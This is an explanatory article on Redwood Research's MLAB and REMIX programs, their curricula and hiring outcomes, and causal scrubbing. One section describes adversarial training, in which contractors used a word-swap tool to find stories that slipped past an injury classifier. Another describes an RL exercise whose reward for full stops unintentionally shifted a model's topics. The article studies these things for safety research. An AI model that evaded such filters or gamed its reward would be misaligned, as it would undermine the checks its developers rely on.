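# Redwood Research's MLAB and REMIX programs and their continuation in ARENA

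## Redwood Research in 2021 and the idea of an alignment bootcamp

The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) was a three-week engineering course that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran in January and August 2022. It was mainly for people who already cared about AI alignment and wanted to learn how to build and train the networks behind modern AI. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The following winter, Redwood ran the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), a month-long research program in which a large group studied how language models work internally. Redwood ran neither program again. Organizers in London drew on the MLAB curriculum for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), an independent bootcamp that had run eight times by mid-2026.

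Redwood was a few months old when it announced the first bootcamp. *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* traces the organization to an earlier project that Buck Shlegeris and several others dropped in mid-2021 to do hands-on alignment research. By October it had ten staff, with Nate Thomas as chief executive, Shlegeris as chief technology officer and Bill Zito as chief operating officer, Redwood wrote on the EA Forum. The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and Redwood recruited heavily from it. Thomas sat on the board with Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and had suggested Redwood's first project, and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy.

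Open Philanthropy was Redwood's main funder. In 2021 it recommended four grants totaling $9,420,000, and in 2022 it added $10,700,000 over 18 months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $1.3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on Redwood.

Redwood Research also created and operated Constellation, a shared Berkeley office for people working on projects meant to benefit the long-run future. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the Alignment Research Center and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, often worked there. A bootcamp participant at Constellation would therefore be around a good part of the small field that might later hire or fund them. Thomas led Redwood for two years and then went on to run Constellation, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. Constellation is now an independent research center. It occupies four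 floors of a downtown office building, according to its job advertisement *Site Operations Lead*.

### The first project and the terms it needs

Redwood's first project began in August 2021 and used fan fiction as its data. The team took a language model that continued stories and tried to stop it from ever writing a continuation in which someone was injured.

Redwood's injury filter was a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called weights. It took in three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, turned them into lists of numbers, and passed those through a series of layers. A basic layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*, adds further weights *b*, and applies a simple function *f*, giving *f*(*Wx* + *b*). The last layer produced a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the proposed sentence described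 an injury.

Training sets a network's weights using a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example that people have labeled with the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, the usual choice is the log loss. If a human has marked a sentence as injurious and the network gives that label a probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*. A badly wrong answer of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0, and a good answer of 0.95 gives about 0.05. The training software works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all of them a small step, and repeats this over the whole dataset. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) began with 166,210 story snippets that contractors had labeled.

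Both the filter and the story generator were transformers, the network design behind GPT-2, BERT and today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention layers let the calculation at one token use information from other tokens. Redwood Research's September 2021 account of the project includes an example where this matters. A character aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the next sentence is "It had the effect that you'd expect." That sentence doesn't mention harm, so a network has to connect "It" with the trigger in the sentence before to recognize the injury. An early version of Redwood's filter classified the snippet as safe.

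Participants in MLAB, REMIX and ARENA build such networks with PyTorch, a library for the programming language Python. PyTorch supplies ready-made layers and does the calculus of training. Once a programmer has computed a loss, the single command `loss.backward()` calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that loss.

Training a neural network produces weights that work but doesn't explain why they work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this by identifying the computations inside the network that produce its behavior. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, studied how small language models of two to four layers predict "is" or "was" as the next word. As Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall, the models relied on a large number of rules of thumb. Individual words make one verb or the other more likely, a capital letter can change how much a word counts, and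 further terms correct the sum.

The injury filter's results were mixed, and Redwood's view of them got worse over time. The generator kept proposing sentences until one scored as safe. Contractors searched for injuries that the filter missed, using a tool that suggested word swaps to lower the injury score, and the team retrained the filter on what they found, a procedure called adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues cut the rate of injurious continuations on ordinary story text from about 2.4% to 0.003% by setting a very strict threshold, before any adversarial training. The adversarial training roughly halved the rate at which contractors could produce failures. The original aim had been a system that never failed, as far as anyone could tell, and Redwood acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* in September 2022 that the team fell well short of it. A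 staff member had taken about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the filter gave it a 0.10% probability of injury. Redwood also apologized for the upbeat tone of its first announcement. Shlegeris later said that the project went "surprisingly badly", and that the team should have begun with a one-month project that would have been acceptable to do badly.

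That verdict came later. In late 2021 the staff thought the work had gone pretty well, and they split Redwood into two research directions, adversarial training and interpretability. They planned the first MLAB with the same optimism about expanding.

### Too few engineers, and few places to hire them

*Technical AI alignment*, Conmy's lay account built on MLAB material, defines the field as finding and solving problems in existing systems that are analogous to those more powerful systems may have. This requires people who can work with existing systems. When Redwood Research advertised for engineers in September 2021, its sample tasks included one that any machine-learning team might set: capping the size of the updates during training, rerunning the training under many settings, and analyzing the results.

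Andy Jones of Anthropic, an AI company focused on safety, thought the need for engineers was new. Jones (2021), in *AI safety needs great engineers*, dated it to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before then, people in AI safety could mostly only predict what might go wrong. Now they could run experiments, but these relied on custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, and few people in the field had invested in the skill of writing it. Jones encouraged readers to apply to one of a handful of groups, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood, if they could write a substantial contribution to a major machine-learning library or get to that point within a month or two. Jones had planned a companion piece for those who could not, but found it much harder to write than expected and pointed them to an existing guide for the time being.

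Jones was recruiting and so had a reason to stress a shortage of engineers. In February 2022, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours updated its *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) to say that the need for engineers seemed greater than before, but the update cites Jones's essay as its example and so adds little independent support. The response to MLAB is better evidence that many people wanted the training. A commenter under Jones's essay quoted Redwood's email to unsuccessful applicants, which said that 500 people had applied and that the organizers had expanded the course from 20 places to 30. The email also said that many of those turned away seemed very promising and competent, so the shortage was partly a shortage of training places.

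From the start, Redwood saw a shortage of employers as one of the field's limits. In the October 2021 discussion, it very roughly estimated that about 100 people were doing alignment research out of concern for human survival: 30 in dedicated organizations, 30 in industry labs, 30 in academia and 10 working independently. It guessed that another 30 to 100 would start if the right institutions existed, and it listed tractable projects, institutions and people as bottlenecks. A bootcamp trains people but doesn't create jobs for them, unless the organization running it is hiring, as Redwood was.

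### The App Academy model

Shlegeris had in mind a school like App Academy, the coding bootcamp he had come to the United States to attend at 19. Kush Patel and Ned Ruggeri, a former Google engineer, started it in 2012. It charged tuition only once a student had found a job they wanted to accept, according to *Interview with Kush Patel, founder of App Academy* (Eggleston, 2014). The in-person course was full-time. In a filing with California's regulator of private colleges, App Academy says each student workstation has two monitors, one keyboard and one mouse, for pair programming. This means two people work on the same code at the same machine, usually with one typing while the other follows, asks questions and catches mistakes.

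In the conversation with Greenblatt, Shlegeris gives two reasons why this worked so well. The first is that beginners lose hours to small obstacles, but can keep programming for most of the day if someone nearby can clear each one in a minute. The second is that many of his classmates worked with an urgency he contrasts with college. They were older people whose first careers had disappointed them, including a wedding photographer from Minnesota who worried about feeding his family. Students also lived together on the office floor.

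MLAB adopted almost all of the practical part. Ruggeri designed the first curriculum with Shlegeris, and participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help. Other courses might have participants read papers or reproduce whole ones. In its May 2022 call for the second course, Redwood Research explained that participants would instead build small things in a carefully planned order, because learners find out much sooner from small exercises whether they have understood.

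App Academy's urgency was harder to copy, because its students' livelihoods were at stake and the school earned nothing from those who found no job. MLAB covered travel, housing and food, and many of its participants were students who could return to their degrees. Its organizers relied on selection to find motivated people, and said they would strongly favor applicants who wanted to work on alignment or in other parts of effective altruism.

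The main curriculum contained very little about alignment, which surprised some participants. Shlegeris held that alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems directly and apply the knowledge later. He also thought the curriculum was not very different from the best one for machine-learning jobs elsewhere. If he was right on both counts, the exercises would do little to steer participants toward safety work, so the program also had to select people who already wanted to do it and rely on the influence of the people they met at Constellation.

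### What MLAB was for

In November 2021, Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong, publicly invited about 20 "technically talented effective altruists" to catch up with modern machine-learning engineering in three weeks.

Shlegeris later said the organizers had hoped, in roughly equal parts, that participants would do good safety research at Redwood, that they would do it at other organizations, and that some would do valuable work other than safety research. His example of the last is Beth Barnes, who attended and whose organization, METR, tests what AI systems can do. When Greenblatt asked how much the aim was to make committed people better at machine learning and how much it was to draw new people into the field, Shlegeris attributed perhaps 70% of the motivation to helping people who were already pretty interested in safety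 improve their chances of getting jobs in it and do those jobs better.

These recollections are inexact. In the same conversation, Shlegeris says the first bootcamp was in December 2021 with about 40 participants, but documents from the time give January 2022 and 28 participants. The 70% figure is best read as "mostly", which the 2021 announcement and the selection policy both support.

If most participants were heading for safety work anyway, counting how many ended up there overstates what the course did. Shlegeris grants that MLAB made no difference to the career choice of many of them. For them, the benefit would be getting hired sooner or doing the job better, and both are hard to measure. There were exceptions. Shlegeris remembers a young trader at a well-known firm who said on arrival that he was very unlikely to give up his salary for AI safety. When they met again a few years later,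 he was working on safety at an AI company.

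## The two MLAB bootcamps of 2022: what they taught and where participants went

The first MLAB ran from January 3 to January 22, 2022, with an optional fourth week for projects. Buck and Nadeau (2022), in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, report that 28 people took part. (Buck is Shlegeris, who posts under his first name.) Redwood scheduled the second course for August 15 to September 2, 2022, and expected to have space for about 40 people. Shlegeris later gave a figure of 40 for the first course, which he may have taken from the second.

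Applicants filled in a form, took online tests, then talked to one of the organizers. Redwood wanted strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, but didn't require expertise in machine learning. It expected about half of the second group to be students and half professionals. When a forum reader asked whether someone with little machine learning experience could be a teaching assistant, Max Nadeau of Redwood replied that such a person would fit better as a participant. Redwood paid its teaching assistants, who had to know the material already or have a month free to study it.

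Two months before the first course, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) outlined one week on PyTorch, one on building transformers and one on training them. (Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which organized the course with Redwood.) The course moved faster than planned. It covered both building and training transformers in the second week, which left the third for splitting work across machines, reinforcement learning and more interpretability.

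### Arrays, images and borrowed weights

Before arriving, participants practiced array programming in PyTorch, which means applying an operation to a whole array (a grid of numbers) at once instead of looping over its entries. In the first week they used this technique to write a renderer, a program that turns a description of a scene into a picture.

A basic renderer follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and works out which surface it hits. Suppose the camera is at *O*, the ray points in direction *D*, and a triangle in the scene has corners *A*, *B* and *C*. The ray meets the triangle's plane where

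*O* + *sD* = *A* + *v*(*B* − *A*) + *w*(*C* − *A*).

Each point has three coordinates, so this is three equations in the three unknowns *s*, *v* and *w*. The ray hits the triangle if *s* is positive, *v* and *w* are both at least zero, and *v* + *w* is at most 1. A 100-by-100-pixel image of a scene with 1,000 triangles gives ten million of these systems. Solving them one by one in a Python loop would take minutes, but PyTorch can solve them together as one large array. The programmer then has to keep track of which dimension of the array stands for pixels and which for triangles, and code for neural networks requires the same tracking of dimensions.

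Participants then built ResNet, an image classifier from 2015. Most of its layers are in blocks that compute *x* + *F*(*x*). Each block adds a correction to its input, so a signal can pass through many layers without fading. Participants wrote all the layers themselves, then loaded pretrained weights.

Loading published weights gives participants a quick and strict test of their own code. The weights come as a file of named arrays, and each array has to go into the matching part of the new network, so loading fails if a layer is missing or the wrong size. If loading succeeds, the participant can run the same photograph through the new network and the original. The outputs should match apart from tiny rounding differences, so a larger gap means the code has a mistake.

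Training a homemade network from scratch is a slower and weaker test of its code than loading pretrained weights. Training fits the weights to whatever calculation the code performs, so a network with a misplaced layer often still learns but ends up somewhat less accurate. A beginner who gets a mediocre result can't easily tell whether the cause is the code, the settings or too little training. Pretrained weights, by contrast, work only with the calculation their developers used. But loading them tests only the path from input to output, not the loss or the code that updates the weights.

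Once participants had a working image classifier, they could start on interpretability. Conmy, writing about favorite parts of the bootcamp, describes a technique for generating an image that the classifier scores highly for a chosen class. It starts from a random image, calculates how changing each pixel would alter the score, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The finished image is meant to show which visual patterns the network associates with the class. After 1,000 steps, Conmy's image looked nothing like a natural one, partly because the method treats neighboring pixels as unrelated. Conmy got a better result by describing the image as a sum of waves and scaling down the finest ones, but even after 2,000 steps it took a lot of imagination to see the chain it was supposed to show.

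The week also covered optimizers, the code that updates the weights. An optimizer needs the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent, the simplest common method, estimates the gradient *g* from a small random batch of examples and replaces each weight *w* with *w* − η*g*, where η is the learning rate. Training overshoots if η is too large and takes too long if it is too small. Participants wrote this and other optimizers, and ran searches on remote machines to find good settings for a simple network.

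### Rebuilding part of PyTorch

Most people who use PyTorch get their gradients from a single command. MLAB participants wrote a simple clone of part of the library and concentrated on backpropagation, the procedure behind that command. A small example shows how it works. Take the loss

*L* = (*ab* − 5)², with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3.

Here *a* and *b* play the part of weights, and training should bring their product to 5. The program first computes the loss in small operations and keeps the results:

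- *p* = *ab* = 6
- *d* = *p* − 5 = 1
- *L* = *d*² = 1

It then works through the same operations in reverse. At each one, it multiplies the gradient arriving from the direction of the loss by the operation's own rate of change. These are called the upstream gradient and the local gradient in Stanford's CS231n, a course on neural networks for computer vision.

- The gradient of *L* with respect to itself is 1.
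- Squaring has a local gradient of 2*d* = 2, so the gradient for *d* is 1 × 2 = 2.
- Subtracting 5 has a local gradient of 1, so the gradient for *p* is also 2.
- The product *ab* changes at rate *b* when *a* changes, so the gradient for *a* is 2 × 3 = 6.
- It changes at rate *a* when *b* changes, so the gradient for *b* is 2 × 2 = 4.

As a check, raising *a* from 2 to 2.01 increases the loss from 1 to 1.0609, a rise of about six times the change in *a*. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves *a* to 1.94 and *b* to 2.96, which reduces the loss from 1 to about 0.55.

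Nudging the weights one at a time like this would be hopeless for a real network, because each of its millions of weights would need a separate run. Backpropagation gets all the gradients from one pass forward and one pass back. To do this for any formula, and not just for this one, a participant's code had to handle several steps:

1. Wrap each number or array in an object that also records which operation produced it and from which inputs. Multiplying *a* and *b* then gives 6 together with a record that the 6 came from multiplying those two objects.
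2. Write a backward rule for every operation. The rule for multiplication receives the upstream gradient *g* and returns *gb* for the first input and *ga* for the second.
3. Sort the recorded operations so that the backward pass reaches a value only after it has dealt with everything computed from that value.
4. Start with a gradient of 1 at the loss and apply the rules in that order, adding the contributions together wherever several operations used the same value.
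5. Store the totals on *a* and *b*, where the optimizer can find them.

The addition in the fourth step is easy to get wrong. If the loss is *a* × *a* and *a* is 3, each use of *a* contributes 3, so the correct gradient is 6. Code that overwrites the first contribution with the second gives 3, and training may still work well enough to hide the mistake.

An engine for single numbers can be very short. The one in *NN II*, a Boston University lecture that builds a small PyTorch-style framework, takes about 63 lines of code, with another 84 for neurons and layers. Working with whole arrays is more complicated. For example, when a program adds a single number to each of 32 outputs, the gradient for that number is the sum of the gradients for all 32 outputs.

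On an optional sixth day, participants could write lower-level programs in CUDA, the language for Nvidia's graphics chips, and compare their speed with that of PyTorch's own versions.

### Transformers from scratch

In the second week, participants built the transformers BERT and GPT-2. In one learner's published solutions, BERT comes on the first day of the week and GPT-2 on the third. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so its calculation at each token can use the tokens on both sides, whereas GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token and can't use later ones.

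Attention is the part that an image network like ResNet doesn't have. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query *q*, the key *k* and the value *v*. The score for how much token *i* should draw on token *j* is *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and *d* is the length of each list. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the output for token *i* is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their shares are about 0.88 and 0.12.

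Participants loaded the real BERT's weights into their own version, as they had with ResNet. Comparing the two models' outputs is especially useful for transformers, because many mistakes leave every array the right size. For example, BERT applies layer normalization after each attention layer, while GPT-2 applies it before. A participant who put it after attention in GPT-2 could still load GPT-2's weights without an error and would notice the mistake only in the output.

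Participants implemented beam search, a method of choosing words from the probabilities GPT-2 produces that keeps several partial sentences going at once. Always taking the most probable next word can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose one word has a probability of 60%, but its best continuation has only 30%, which makes 18% for the pair. Another word has 40% and a continuation with 90%, which makes 36%. Beam search would find the second pair because it keeps both first words.

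They also fine-tuned both networks, which means training them further on a narrower task. They trained BERT to sort text into categories and GPT-2 to imitate a particular collection of writing. This was similar to Redwood's own work on the injury filter and the story generator.

### Many machines, and rewards

Large networks take too long to train on one chip and may not fit on it, so participants learned three ways to divide the work. In data-parallel training, every chip holds a full copy of the network and processes a different part of the batch. With four chips and a batch of 64 examples, each chip processes 16. The chips then average their gradients so the copies stay identical. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits a single layer, so each chip multiplies by only part of that layer's table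 of weights.

The other main topic of the third week was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labeled answers. Participants studied deep Q-networks (DQNs) and policy gradient methods. A DQN estimates the total future reward of each possible action. Its training target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the most reward that can follow. With a reward of 1, a discount of 0.9 and an estimate of 5 for the best next action, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising those of actions that led to high reward.

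Participants then applied reinforcement learning to language models, where each action is the choice of the next token. Conmy rewarded a model for the number of full stops in its text and adjusted only its final layer. Before this training, ten continuations of "Good morning" covered varied subjects, including music production. Afterward, by Conmy's count, three of ten were little more than strings of full stops. The other seven were political and mentioned figures such as President Trump and the Queen. Conmy wondered whether the model had shifted to politics because news stories have shorter sentences, but didn't find this very convincing.

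The exercise let a participant produce and examine an alignment problem. The reward was for punctuation, but the training also unintentionally changed what the model wrote about. Conmy called the experience very eye-opening. Ten continuations of a single prompt are a small sample, however, and Conmy didn't establish the cause.

The third week also had an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem posed by the Alignment Research Center of getting a network to report what it has computed even when people can't check the answer. Those who stayed for the fourth week worked on their own projects and could ask alignment researchers questions. Redwood planned to teach transformer interpretability more systematically in the second course, because its staff had worked on the subject a lot since January. The second course might also include more mathematics.

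### Fast feedback and little alignment

This was a lot of material for three weeks. Participants had daily lectures and readings as well as pair programming, and Buck and Nadeau strongly advised the next group not to take on anything else at the same time. They also warned that not everyone would finish all the exercises, and they would rather participants understood the material deeply than got through all of it.

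The transformer exercises gave the quick feedback that Shlegeris wanted. A participant whose attention layer is wrong can find out within minutes, because its output doesn't match BERT's. Someone who tries to replicate a whole paper may train a network for days, get a lower score than the published one and have a dozen possible explanations for the gap. Reading gives even less feedback, since a person can follow an equation and still be unable to turn it into code.

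Shlegeris acknowledged that his approach probably also reflected some slightly unusual beliefs about how to do machine-learning research, but said that many of the researchers he had talked to mostly agreed with him. Prepared exercises also don't give students practice in choosing a problem, dividing it into steps and making sure it has an answer, which researchers have to do for themselves. At MLAB, only the optional project week gave much practice in this.

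In Redwood's survey at the end of the first course, participants said it was more useful than they had expected, and many were surprised by how much they liked implementing things. Several had worried that they knew too much or too little machine learning, but were glad to find the content valuable anyway.

In the same survey, participants expressed surprise at how little alignment the main curriculum contained. Shlegeris replied that the skills are the same either way, with the exception of interpretability, which he had emphasized throughout. He thought it was a good way to get to know the systems and would be useful for several kinds of alignment research. Participants also heard about alignment outside the exercises, in question sessions with researchers and in a lot of casual conversation.

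The reply is convincing about engineering, since backpropagation works the same way whatever the network is for. It is less convincing about choosing what to work on, because someone can learn to train a transformer without learning which safety problems are important or why. MLAB relied on its selection of applicants for that knowledge. *ML4G 2.0*, the teaching material for ML for Good's later bootcamp for beginners in machine learning, draws on MLAB and ARENA and describes both as mainly about engineering. The ML for Good course has many more workshops on strategy, governance and the concepts of AI safety.

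### What participants thought of it

Participants in the second group gave an average of 9.2 out of 10 when Redwood surveyed them on how likely they were to recommend future MLAB programs to a friend or colleague. The figure comes from Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, an advertisement for Redwood's next program. They don't say how many participants answered. This can matter because people who drop out of a course are likely to think less of it, and a survey can miss them. The *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, about another program that summer, warns that its survey overrepresents people who finished the course, because only they had to fill it in to get their final payment. MLAB was short and in person, so it may have had fewer dropouts, but the same caution applies.

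Even with a full response, a recommendation score measures how much people valued the experience, not what they learned to do. Separate accounts from participants do support the high opinion of the teaching. Beth Barnes (ElizabethBarnes on the EA Forum) called MLAB the best teaching or learning experience she had ever had, by a fairly wide margin, but added that she was socially very close to Redwood and so not really impartial.

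A participant in the summer course said that its quality was really impressive but that they got only a moderate amount out of it, and expected it would have been much more useful a year or two earlier. This fits badly with the survey finding that a strong background was no obstacle, although someone could find the course worthwhile and still have taken it too late to get the most from it.

### Hires and counterfactual impact

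Redwood hired three participants from the first course and offered a job to a fourth, who chose a job outside alignment but within effective altruism. About two-thirds of the 28 participants were students who couldn't start work immediately. If all four offers went to people who could start immediately, Redwood wanted to hire nearly half of the people available. It also hired three of the teaching assistants, for a total of six hires, a large number for an organization that had ten staff in October 2021.

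It is harder to know how many of these people would have ended up in the same jobs without MLAB. A program's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 15 participants now work on AI safety and 12 of them would have done so anyway. The course then added three people to the field. Nobody can directly observe how many would have done so anyway.

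The lessons can't explain much of why Redwood hired MLAB's teaching assistants, who already knew the material or had studied it beforehand. But the bootcamp let them and Redwood work together for several weeks, and an employer learns more from that than from an interview. Greenblatt's case was similar. He and Shlegeris recall that he came to write curriculum material and be a teaching assistant, and that Redwood then moved him to research. MLAB was a good way to recruit people like these, whether or not it taught well. Redwood might have found some of them through ordinary applications, since it already recruited heavily among effective altruists.

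The best evidence that MLAB helped other employers comes from ARC Evals, the part of the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. Elizabeth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, responded to criticism of Redwood in spring 2023 by writing that Redwood's community building had been her team's biggest single source of hires, bringing in three employees and two people on work trials. This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction score because ARC Evals had chosen to pay these people. But Barnes was counting everyone who had come through MLAB or REMIX or had applied to or worked at Redwood, so MLAB alone could account for far fewer than five. Some of them might also have joined ARC Evals anyway.

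Years later, Shlegeris thought that many MLAB alumni, "maybe the majority", were working on AI safety, though he didn't credit the bootcamp with a lot of those careers. Redwood's selection process is a good reason for that caution. It had about 500 applicants for 28 places, so it could pick the people most likely to enter the field by themselves. With good selection, one would expect a high share of alumni to work on safety even if the teaching had achieved nothing.

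Some courses have also recorded what participants were doing beforehand. *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), a report on another course of that year, states in its title that the share working on AI safety was 5% before and 37% after. The earlier figure makes it possible to exclude people who were already in the field, but some of the others would have moved into it anyway. The promising applicants whom MLAB narrowly turned away would make a better comparison. If, for example, half of the participants and a third of these applicants had gone into safety work, that would suggest MLAB led about one participant in six into the field, rather than one in two.

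## REMIX, winter 2022-23: interpretability research by a large group

REMIX paid participants to study existing neural networks, whereas MLAB had taught people to build networks. Nadeau and colleagues announced REMIX on October 27, 2022, less than two months after the second MLAB. They expected 30 to 50 people to come to Berkeley for at least a month each. They thought participants could plausibly make important discoveries because so few researchers worked on mechanistic interpretability.

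### One week of training, then research

Only the first week followed MLAB's format of pair programming and prepared exercises. The announcement gives an approximate schedule:

- **Monday:** use Redwood's software to read and alter the internal values of a network.
- **Tuesday:** reproduce results about induction heads, the parts of a small language model that continue repeated text.
- **Wednesday:** investigate the same heads with causal scrubbing, Redwood's new method for testing explanations of a network.
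- **Thursday:** reproduce some of Redwood's causal scrubbing results on a small network that judges whether parentheses are balanced.
- **Friday:** reproduce some of Redwood's results on indirect object identification, a behavior of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2.

Participants would then work in small groups, each trying to explain some behavior of a model, usually GPT-2 small. They would present their findings and criticize those of other groups. By default, Redwood staff would direct the research, so participants did not need to bring a research plan. Redwood also wanted a few team leaders to come early, stay for about two months and advise the others.

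Redwood covered housing and travel, as it had for MLAB, and also paid participants for their time. Because REMIX was a research sprint and not purely a course, Redwood couldn't guarantee visas for people from abroad.

Redwood had favored committed applicants for MLAB, but it accepted REMIX applications from people who were unsure about a future in alignment or had no interest in effective altruism. Applicants needed Python, linear algebra and some practice with array software, but no background in interpretability. Redwood particularly wanted people who had done empirical research in any field, such as economics, biology or physics. Controlled experiments on a network are unusually easy, since a researcher can change one feature of the input, rerun the network with everything else unchanged and read any internal value. A Redwood researcher quoted in the announcement found it easy to form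 hunches about a network but hard to find good tests for them.

Redwood planned for most people to attend in December, January or both, and an organizer expected the largest group in January. Redwood later described REMIX as a month-long program that ran "for the first time" in the winter of 2022-23. The number who came is less certain. The critics of Redwood whom Barnes answered in spring 2023 wrote that it had brought in 30 to 50 junior people, but the announcement gave the same range, so they may have copied it.

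### Three behaviors to learn from

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which each run the attention calculation with their own weights, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that processes each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total for the token, and the final total determines the prediction. A researcher can therefore replace one part's activations, the numbers it produces for a particular input, and see how the prediction changes. Redwood already had an explanation of this kind for each of the three behaviors in the training week.

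Induction heads use repetition in a text to predict the next token. If a text has mentioned "Harriet Vane" and then reaches "Harriet" again, "Vane" is a good guess for the next word. In a network with two attention layers, a head in the first layer can mark each token with the identity of the one before it, so "Vane" is marked as following "Harriet". At the second "Harriet", the query of an induction head in the second layer matches the key at "Vane". The head then attends to "Vane" and raises its probability.

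The parentheses network had a simpler job, which was to decide whether a string of parentheses was balanced. The string `(())` is balanced, but `())(` is not, even though it has two of each kind, because its third character closes a parenthesis that was never opened. Redwood thought three heads passed the important information to the output. Two of them tested whether the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and started with an opening one. The other tested whether the nesting depth ever went below zero, working from the right-hand end of the string.

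Indirect object identification was the only one of the three that Redwood had studied in a full language model. Given "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", GPT-2 small predicts "Bob", not "Alice". One way to do this is to find both names, rule out the repeated one and copy the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues, describes the circuit responsible, which is made up of seven kinds of attention head. (At MLAB, Conmy had earlier trained a model to write full stops.) The researchers were surprised that some heads pass on a word's position instead of the word itself.

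Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three standards. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains every part the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. Their circuit did much better than a simpler one but failed the hardest tests. When they removed its influence, the model lost surprisingly little of its ability to do the task. Other heads changed their behavior and compensated, but the researchers didn't know why or how.

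### How causal scrubbing works

Until then, judging an explanation of a network had mostly required an expert who understood both the explanation and the network's behavior to decide whether the evidence was good enough. Redwood could not have done this reliably for dozens of newcomers at once, and it regarded the lack of a clear standard as a big obstacle to research by large groups. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed an automatic test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* and invited readers to try it in person at REMIX.

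A researcher starts with a diagram of the network's actual computation, showing which parts feed into which. The researcher then draws a simplified computation meant to explain the behavior and matches each of its steps to a part of the network. Parts without a match count as irrelevant.

Chan and colleagues use the example of a small network that takes three numbers and outputs true or false. Under the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, and part B does the same for the second. Part D combines their results and represents "true" if either number is above 3. Part C and the third number don't matter. With some extra inputs made up for illustration, the test goes like this:

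1. Pick a random input, say (5, 6, 7). At least one of its first two numbers is above 3, so D should represent "true".
2. If the hypothesis is right, any other input for which D represents "true" should do just as well. Pick one at random, say (8, 0, 4), and use it to decide what D receives.
3. For (8, 0, 4), A should represent "yes" and B "no". Choose a random input with a first number above 3 for A, such as (9, 1, 2), and one with a second number of 3 or less for B, such as (2, 3, 8).
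4. A should use only the first number, so let it keep the 9 but give it the second and third numbers of some random input. Treat B the same way, letting it keep its 3.
5. Take C's activation from any input at all.
6. Run the rest of the network on this mixture and calculate the loss, using the correct answer for the original input.
7. Repeat this many times and average the losses.

The network should still answer "true", because each new activation either means the same as the one it replaced or doesn't affect the answer. If A in fact depends on the third number, A's activation will often be wrong and the loss will tend to rise.

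The final score compares this scrubbed loss with two others. One is the network's ordinary loss. The other is a random baseline, which researchers get by shuffling the correct answers so that they no longer have anything to do with the network's outputs. The share of performance recovered is

(*L*random − *L*scrubbed) / (*L*random − *L*model).

If the random baseline is 0.7, the network's own loss is 0.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.3, the score is (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.2), or 80%. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't strictly a share.

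Researchers had often tested whether part of a network mattered by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Redwood objected that this can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. It can also miss a part that matters. Suppose a network normally relies on one part but has learned to use a backup whenever that part outputs zero. Zeroing the part activates the backup, so performance hardly changes and the part looks irrelevant. If researchers instead replace the part's activation with one from a different input, the backup stays off and the network makes mistakes.

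### The published scores

In *Causal Scrubbing*, the main post on the method, Chan and colleagues reported results for the parentheses network and for induction heads in a two-layer language model without MLPs.

| Network | Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | The three heads matter, and the two counting heads get their information in a specified way | 88% |
| Parentheses | The three heads matter, and the depth head gets its information in a specified way | 84% |
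| Parentheses | All of these claims together | 72% |
| Two-layer language model | Simple account of induction | 35% |
| Two-layer language model | Revised account of induction | 86% |

The parentheses score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. A single run of the most detailed version could combine activations from 51 different inputs. Chan and colleagues concluded that their claims were reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways.

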